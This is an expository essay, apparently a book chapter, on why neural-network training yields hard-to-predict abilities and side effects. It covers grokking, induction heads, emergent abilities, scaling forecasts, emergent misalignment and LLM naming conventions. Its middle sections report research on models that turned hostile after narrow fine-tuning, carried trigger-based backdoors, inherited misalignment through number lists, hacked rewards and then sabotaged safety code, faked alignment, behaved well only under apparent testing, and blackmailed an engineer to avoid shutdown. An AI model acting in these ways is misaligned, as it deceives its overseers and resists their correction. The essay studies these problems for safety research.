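Designers have some control over whether grokking happens. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They explained it by plotting error against the size of a network's weights. Training error is low at every size above some value, while test error is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink into the range where it generalises.

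*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) links grokking to self-organised criticality, the tendency of some systems to bring themselves to a tipping point. In the standard example, sand trickles onto a pile until it is so steep that one more grain can set off an avalanche of any size. Wang put the gradients of small networks through an artificial process in which large values spill over onto their neighbours, and measured how the largest avalanche grew with the number of parameters, *N*. It grew roughly as *N*^0.9 before the transition and *N*^1.2 after it. This is weak evidence about grokking, because Wang trained and tested the networks on the same four-entry table, so the test could not measure generalisation. Wang reports the same pattern for modular arithmetic in a companion study. Even if the pattern holds up, it would give little warning, because the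 exponent changes during the transition.

### Induction heads

Early in training, language models go through a sudden change involving attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in a text to another. For each word fragment, a head gives a weight to every earlier fragment and copies information from those with high weights.

Suppose fragment B followed fragment A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again. A head in one layer has already attached to each fragment information about the fragment before it. A head in a later layer uses that information to find B, the fragment that came after the earlier A, and makes B more likely as the next output. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call the second head an induction head. It follows a rule instead of looking up memorised phrases, so it works even on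 random sequences the model has never seen.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads cause most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use what came earlier in a text. They measured this ability by how much lower a model's error was on the 500th fragment of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4, and stayed there. At 0.4, a model typically gives the correct fragment about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. In models of many sizes, the rise came after 2.5 to 5 billion fragments of training text, which is 1 or 2 per cent of the way through a large model's training.

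Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also altered models to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. One-layer models can't normally form induction heads, and they never became good at in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could form them, one-layer models became good at in-context learning and deeper models did so sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and the match in timing is less exact because there were only about 15 snapshots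 per training run.

A cruder method may perform part of the task until induction heads form. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that in a small transformer that learned to match items with labels, the first layer contributed directly to the answers early in training. By the end of training, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent.

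In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the order in which the parts of an induction head form. Their simplified two-layer model is given a list of *N* labelled items and has to give the label of one of them. They proved that training moves the model along only 19 directions, however many parameters it has, and found in experiments that three of these directions make up the induction head.

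The output layer learns first. Attention is still spread evenly, so the model can only output an average of the whole list, but this average contains the right label and is better than nothing. The second attention layer then learns to pick out the right label, using a faint signal that even an untrained first layer provides. Its updates are proportional to 1/*N*², so this stage is slow. The first layer then receives a strong signal and learns quickly. The total time grows with the square of *N*, so a list twice as long takes about four times as long to learn. As in the linear network, the jump comes late because each part learns slowly until the others work, and roughly when it will come can be calculated. But the proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every step uses all possible data, so the training it describes involves no randomness.

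Chance strongly affects when a language model learns a particular ability, and sometimes whether it does, even though small models go through the same broad phases of learning whatever the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines individual abilities in language models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Every model with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually passed, but at widely different training steps. Some of the smaller models learned the task, while others of the same size never did.

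The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved snapshots. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, which recovered most of the ability. The rest of the earlier model was already nearly able to do the task, but its heads were not yet attending to the right places.

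They tested this explanation by training transformers to predict one-row cellular automata like Wolfram's. The models learned easily when the rows were short, but with 512 cells in a row they made no progress in 10,000 training steps, although the rules were no harder. When the researchers pushed attention towards the three cells that determine each new cell, the models learned almost at once. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one is another chance of finding the pattern. This could be why larger language models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. However, the language models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and their tasks were elementary.

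### Are the jumps real?

The best-known dispute about sudden abilities concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from smaller models would not predict it. On many tests, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

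Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities often seem to appear abruptly because of how they are scored. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right and its accuracy on each step is 0.80, it succeeds 0.80¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of the time. At 0.95, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Improving by the same amount from 0.50 to 0.65 would raise its success rate only from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, a change that would be hard to detect with a hundred questions. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like sudden improvement on the task. Scores that give credit for each step, or for the probability of the right answer, often rise smoothly.

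This makes forecasting easier in principle, since one can extend the smooth trend and calculate the success rate from it. But the calculation magnifies any error in the forecast. If someone expects an accuracy of 0.93 per step and the model reaches 0.97, it will complete 74 per cent of ten-step tasks instead of the expected 48. On tasks of a hundred steps, it will succeed nearly 70 times as often as expected. People who use a model to write software or run a business care about finished tasks, so a jump in the number completed can still matter a great deal to them, even if accuracy per step improves smoothly.

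In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note that Schaeffer and colleagues left 8 per cent of the most abrupt tasks in one large benchmark unexplained. Zhao's team suspected that chance was the missing factor, because researchers usually train only one model at each size. They therefore trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

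Networks with fewer than three layers always failed. From three layers up, the results split into two groups: some networks added the longer numbers well, and others failed. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with network size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size, and a researcher with a single run per size would probably have seen a jump too. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on the largest error on any digit.

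Suppose a training run succeeds 20 per cent of the time for a small model, 50 per cent for a medium one and 80 per cent for a large one. A laboratory that trains one of each has a 64 per cent chance of seeing failure switch to success once as size increases. In half of those cases it will conclude that the ability appears at the medium size, and in the other half at the large size, although the chance of success rises by the same amount at each step.

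To avoid repeating full training runs, Zhao and colleagues took trained language models with half a billion and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised their last attention layer and output layer, and trained them further with 80 random seeds. Multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the new data. The smaller models split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All the larger models scored roughly 25 per cent or more. The split was not visible in the smaller models' average error on their training text, which formed a single smooth cluster. These results resemble what happens in ordinary training, but only part of each model started from random values, and much of what emerged was the ability to follow a format.

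Larger networks aren't always more predictable. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler, wrong one. Three-layer networks mostly scored about 70 per cent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

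Both sides in the dispute were partly right. A harsh score can make an ability seem to jump, but a single training run can also produce a real jump, at a model size that depends on the random seed. To forecast an ability, designers would therefore need to estimate both how likely it is to appear and how good it will be if it does.

### What designers can forecast

Average error is the property of large language models that designers forecast best. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that if neither the data nor the length of training is a constraint, error *L* depends on the number of parameters *N* as

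*L*(*N*) = (*N*c/*N*)^0.076

where *N*c is a constant that they fitted to their measurements. Ten times as many parameters multiply the error by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so each tenfold increase cuts it by about 16 per cent. Similar formulas cover the amount of data and computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of that model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

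Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a language model's average error falls smoothly because the model acquires a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly but at different times. The linear network would behave similarly if it had thousands of patterns of different strengths to learn. It would learn each pattern suddenly, but its total error would fall smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues regard their results as support for the quantization model. If the model is correct, a smooth fall in average error is no evidence that any particular ability will improve smoothly, and the error curve doesn't show which skill comes next.

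Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI's researchers also tried to forecast how well it would write short computer programs. They extended a trend from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They used the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities did not follow the trend from smaller models. For example, larger models had been getting steadily worse at judging whether a bet had been wise, whatever its outcome, until GPT-4 did very well.

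Forecasters have no trend to extend when smaller models lack an ability altogether. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models, and more fine-tuning data reduces the necessary size further. By extending this relationship back to no fine-tuning, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This gives useful warning about the next model, but OpenAI forecast average error over a much wider range. Forecasters must also know which ability to test for. Nanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 30 per cent increase in parameters was enough to produce reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

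Broad averages over many tasks are easier to extrapolate. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and that the horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026.

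By then the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so the comparison with 2025 is rough. Extending the old trend would still have correctly predicted rapid exponential growth, but would have greatly underestimated its speed. The tasks are also mostly software problems with checkable answers, and a time horizon doesn't show which tasks a model will fail.

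The trend for hacking, a narrower and more dangerous ability, was off by less, but still by enough to matter. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. An organisation that had used the trend to decide when to strengthen its defences would have expected the ability, but about seven months too late.

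## Why does training on one thing change behaviour elsewhere?

Designers usually know what a round of training is meant to change, but often find out only afterwards what else it changed. Reflection AI trained its Beam model partly on tasks, such as customer service, in which a simulated user left out information and the model had to ask for it. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations too. To reduce them, the company added penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking instead of answering.

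In some other experiments, a narrow change to the training data has made a model hostile to people, which is more serious than asking needless questions. In others, it has made a model behave better. The same mechanism can probably produce all these results.

### Why changes spread

Suppose a shared parameter *p* adds 3*p* to the harmfulness of a model's answers in every subject. Each subject also has its own parameter, such as *c* for code, which affects only that subject. All the parameters start at zero, so every answer is harmless. Engineers then fine-tune the model on examples of harmful code until the harmfulness of its code, 3*p* + *c*, reaches 1.

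The error is ½(3*p* + *c* − 1)². Its slope with respect to *p* is three times its slope with respect to *c*, so *p* rises three times as fast. Training ends with *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1. Medical answers, which were not in the data, now have a harmfulness of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

Setting *c* to 1 and leaving *p* at zero would have fitted the examples just as well without affecting medicine. Gradient descent finds a different solution because using the shared parameter requires less total change. The squared changes add up to 0.1 for that solution and 1 for the narrow one. The data are underspecified, in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because they fit both solutions. The strength of the shared connection, set by earlier training, determines which one gradient descent finds.

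Engineers can add examples of harmless answers in other subjects, but a few are not enough. If they add harmless medical examples, training partly reverses the change to *p* and partly adds a separate correction for medicine, which does not affect answers about law or cookery.

| Other subjects with harmless examples in the data | Harmfulness in a subject absent from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
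| 1 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.10 |

In a language model, the shared part may be something like a character. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* illustrates this "persona theory" with a model that has learned to predict text written by three people: rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. The model has in effect built three predictors, and it uses whichever fits the current text. If engineers fine-tuned it on rude replies about cookery, the simplest adjustment might be to use the Larry predictor more often, whatever the subject.

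### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case of unwanted spread. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed hostile or harmful aims. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time.

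Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. The same insecure code also had no noticeable effect of this kind when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, which apparently depended on what the examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write such code. In another version, the code was insecure only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and almost none otherwise, so someone testing it without the marker would have missed the misalignment.

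Other researchers have found parts of the model that behave much like the shared parameter *p*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training. The training had increased the activity of one feature, which in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) extracted an internal direction from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different harmful data, which greatly reduced their misalignment.

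A narrow solution exists. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice while penalising changes in its answers on other subjects, and it became harmful only in medicine. But the general solution fitted the medical examples better for a parameter change of the same size, as in the calculation above. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

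The persona explanation fits the controls, the internal features and the ease of reversal, but it doesn't explain why the effect is so uneven. Most answers from the fine-tuned GPT-4o were still harmless, and Betley and colleagues found much weaker effects in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when, unlike the insecure code, it looks harmless to a careful reader. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reply that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the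 time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without that instruction had no comparable effect.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that had been trained on insecure code, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

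The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose both begin with the same parameters, and the teacher then shifts by a small amount δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs change by about *J*δ, where *J* is the table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent towards those outputs, its parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own shift is

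δ · *J*ᵀ*J*δ = |*J*δ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the inputs have nothing to do with what the teacher learned. In a model with a different starting point, the same parameter does a different job, and the argument fails.

The proof covers only a single small training step, so it doesn't show how much of a trait will transfer in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check this explanation on the GPT models that showed the effect most reliably. LoRA can't explain every case, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small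 image network trained without it. The student network was trained on images of random noise to imitate outputs unrelated to digits, and it learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 50 per cent accuracy.

If LoRA is the main cause in language models, designers could avoid most of the problem by changing how they fine-tune. Otherwise they need to know which model produced their data, because they can't tell by reading the data what another model will learn from it.

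### When a model learns to cheat

In these experiments, people chose data with a hidden fault. Reinforcement learning can introduce a fault that nobody chose, because a model may discover an unintended way to get a high reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reward hacking changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. One cheat made the testing program stop early and report success.

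Around the time the model learned to cheat, it did worse on all the tests of misalignment, although training had never rewarded the behaviour they measured. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned. Safety training based on ordinary chat then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

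MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the cheats and picked tasks that allowed them, so these rates don't estimate what ordinary training produces. They also tested a remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This result is more informative about the mechanism because, as with the computer-security class, only the apparent meaning of the behaviour differed.

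Penalising a model for cheating can teach it to cheat in ways that a monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead direct the updates from detected cheats into a separate set of parameters, chosen in advance, which they delete after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheats that the monitor could not detect.

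A language model can also come to use a shortcut more often while its ordinary performance score holds steady or improves. This sometimes happened in the four artificial environments with loopholes that *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes, where models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. Some shortcuts spread through later training or became harder to remove.

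### Good behaviour that spreads

Anthropic has also tried to make good behaviour spread. In a fictional scenario that the company published in 2025, its Claude 4 models and those of other developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. The main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three scenarios, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

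Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious approach of training on similar scenarios. They generated about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted temptation, totalling some 30 million word fragments, but training on these reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then regenerated the assistant's replies with extra instructions, such as to act openly and within accepted norms, and left those instructions out of the training data. The new replies more often explained the ethical reasons for the decision. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

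The researchers got the same improvement from 3 million tokens (word fragments) of very different conversations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant had no tools and nothing at stake. Training on the advice also produced the best result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment. The original test alone would not have shown this difference between the two methods.

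The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 did behave worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. To change how models expect an AI to behave, they trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters behaving well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

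Training on insecure code changed a model's behaviour well beyond coding, yet training on thousands of examples of resisting temptation had little effect outside similar situations. One possible reason is that a generally well-behaved model can fit those examples with a small local change, such as learning to recognise the set-up, while learning from a reasoned explanation draws on concepts the model uses in many other situations. The results fit this account, but Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot fully explain several of their findings and that this limits how well they can predict the methods' effects in new settings.

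Anthropic's interpretability researchers were less encouraged seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the successful methods were selected through a long search in which other variants had less effect.

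In a study from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took a different approach and used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits like truthfulness, in fields such as health and education. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside those fields. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, but found much weaker effects in two other models. They suspect that their artificial data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Whatever the cause, a designer could not have assumed that the method would work on the next model.

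### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

A reward depends on what a model does, and several motives can lead to the same action. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training therefore leaves motivations even more underspecified than actions. One possibility that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it takes the grader to reward. (The grader is whatever assigns the score.)

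Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points. The boat is hacking its reward but has no concept of a grader. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking it if it decides against faking its test results because a grader would probably notice. Its behaviour is what the designers wanted, but might change if it concluded that nobody was checking.

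Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does the right thing for other reasons. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain feature *f*, such as a particular way of writing a loop in code, while the model's developer prefers the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary tasks and calculate

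grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − (rate of *f* when the developer wants *f*)

If a model used *f* in 90 per cent of its programs regardless of what it had learned about graders, the gap would be zero. If the rates were 70 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would be in the developer's favour.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, whether the grader was compared with the developer or the user. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed small. In a test where a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise, learning that graders reward honesty affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. Another late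 version showed the same tendency without being taught what graders reward. When asked for a random odd number, it noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4.

The measure also worked on models whose habits the researchers already knew. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, had a gap of 33 points on one coding feature, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86. A version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, had learned hacking less thoroughly and had a much smaller gap.

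The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in so many ways, including their training tasks, that comparing them can't show what made o3 more reward-seeking.

### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

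*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Reflection AI's equation for predicting its own model's behaviour shows how selection of this kind can work. For each task, the model produces a group of answers. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share π of the answers, and earns *g* standard deviations more than the alternatives. Advantages average zero, so the behaviour's average advantage is (1 − π)*g* and that of the alternatives is −π*g*. Training then changes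 the log-weight of each, a measure of its strength in the model, in proportion to its share times its advantage. That adds an amount proportional to *g*π(1 − π) to the behaviour and takes the same amount from the alternatives. The log-odds of the behaviour, *L* = ln(π/(1 − π)), therefore change at the rate

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training recipe and *t* counts batches. Population geneticists use similar equations for the spread of genes.

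A behaviour with positive *g* spreads, one with negative *g* declines, and one with *g* near zero stays as common as it was. Solving the equation shows that the starting share matters a lot. One unit of time here is 1/(2κη*g*) batches.

| Share of answers at the start | Share after 50 units | Units needed to reach half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1,013 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 108 |
| 10% | 97% | 13 |

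All three behaviours earn the same reward, but only the most common one takes over in a run of this length. Even designers who know the exact reward can't predict which behaviours training will strengthen unless they know what the model already does.

The same arithmetic gives a simple version of van der Weij and colleagues' prediction. Suppose that in every environment, 1 per cent of a model's answers involve considering what the grader will reward. In each environment the model also has a local habit, which appears in 10 per cent of its answers there and earns the same reward. If engineers train the model in only one environment, the log-weight of the local habit at first grows ten times as fast as that of considering the grader. If they spread the same number of batches over twenty environments, each local habit gains in only one batch out of twenty. Considering the grader gains in every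 batch, so its log-weight grows twice as fast as that of any local habit.

At equal reward, the general strategy starts ahead if its share is larger than the local habit's share divided by the number of environments. This assumes that a gain in one environment carries over completely to the others, which no one has shown for real models. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two cases is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* found a nearly straight one in a more detailed toy model of the same question.

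Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that variety helped. When they added unused tools and more elaborate instructions to their safety training, behaviour improved faster in the blackmail scenario and similar ones. The two results are compatible if varied training reinforces whatever earns reward across all the tasks. That may be a general reluctance to do harm in safety training, and attention to the grader in a large collection of programming and reasoning tasks with imperfect graders.

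### Can designers foresee the side effects?

Some side effects are predictable before training starts, provided that designers have the model they are about to train and know which trait to look for. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, worked with two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, they instructed a model to be sycophantic, then instructed it not to be, and subtracted its average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. The result is a direction, *v*, in the model's internal space. For a set of training examples, they then calculated

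Δ*P* = average of [(activity on the training answer − activity on the model's own answer) · *v*]

where both answers are to the same question. A large positive value means that the examples are more sycophantic than the model, by the model's own internal measure, so training on them should move it that way.

The further fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model tended to show that trait. Across many data sets, covering evil, sycophancy and the invention of facts, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That distance is known only after training, but Δ*P*, which can be calculated without training, also predicted the traits well. In real conversations, it picked out harmful examples that another language model had judged harmless. The vector for one trait often predicted another trait too, with correlations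 of 0.34 to 0.86, so the vectors are not entirely specific to their own traits.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the original model's activity while it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Emergent misalignment is therefore uneven partly because of what the model was like before it was trained on the harmful data.

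For reinforcement learning, Reflection AI made forecasts from a few dozen groups of scored answers collected just before training began. It fitted the constant κη on one completed run and reused it. Over 318 runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, which means the forecasts accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation. A simpler forecast, based on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46 and accounted for about 21 per cent. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular faults, as detected by an automatic grader, would increase or decrease under different rewards. Reflection AI used such forecasts to suppress habits like needless formatting.

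Observing a short stretch of training can improve the forecast further. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one dominant component of the parameter changes accounts for over 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning ability and grows almost in a straight line. In tests on eight models, extending this line from early in training made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. Those figures cover only the ability the designers were training, and a side effect could depend on the remaining parameter changes.

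Each of these forecasts starts from a trait, score or fault that someone has already chosen to measure. Before Betley and colleagues published their results on insecure code, a survey showed that experts found such an outcome highly unexpected. A persona vector for evil might have flagged the 6,000 examples, but only if someone had thought to use it on programming exercises.

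## What happens when learning systems interact or keep learning after release?

Before release, a company tests a model with fixed parameters on inputs that its testers chose. After release, other AI systems may supply the inputs, and those systems may be reacting to what the model did earlier. The released system may also change, because it keeps a memory of past work or because engineers continue to update its parameters. In both cases, its behaviour comes to depend on events that happened after testing.

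### How a group of models settles on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game, with each group made up of copies of one language model. In each round, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each then learned what its partner had chosen. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, but the agent wasn't told it belonged to a group. There was no reward for agreement across the group.

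At first most pairs failed to match. Several names became about equally popular, then one spread until every agent used it. Three of the four models reached this point within 15 rounds of 24 games each. Groups of 200 agents took a similar number of rounds. As on the ants' bridge, a small early lead grew because each success made the same choice more likely next time.

The letters were all equally good, but some won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and recorded which one Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, chose after different histories.

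| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It played Q and its partner played M | 95% |
| It played M and its partner played Q | 0.5% |
| It played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |
| It played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |

With an empty memory, Llama has no detectable preference for either letter. After one failed game, it nearly always switches to its partner's letter. The last two histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent that picks M 85 per cent of the time after one should pick it 15 per cent of the time after the other, but Llama picks it 55 per cent of the time. This asymmetry gives M an advantage from the third game onwards, and later games increase it.

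The single model has such a bias but shows it only after certain histories. This description is more accurate than the common one, in which only the group has the bias. A tester could find the bias in the single model by inventing those histories, but only if the tester thought to do so.

The researchers also tested how firmly a group holds to a convention. Once every agent used one letter, they added agents that always played the other. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest depended on the model and the starting letter, and ranged from 2 per cent (one agent among about 48) to 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that began with the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. For most of the models, the added agents had only 30 rounds to convert the rest, so smaller shares might be enough given more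 time.

### Larger groups can be easier to predict

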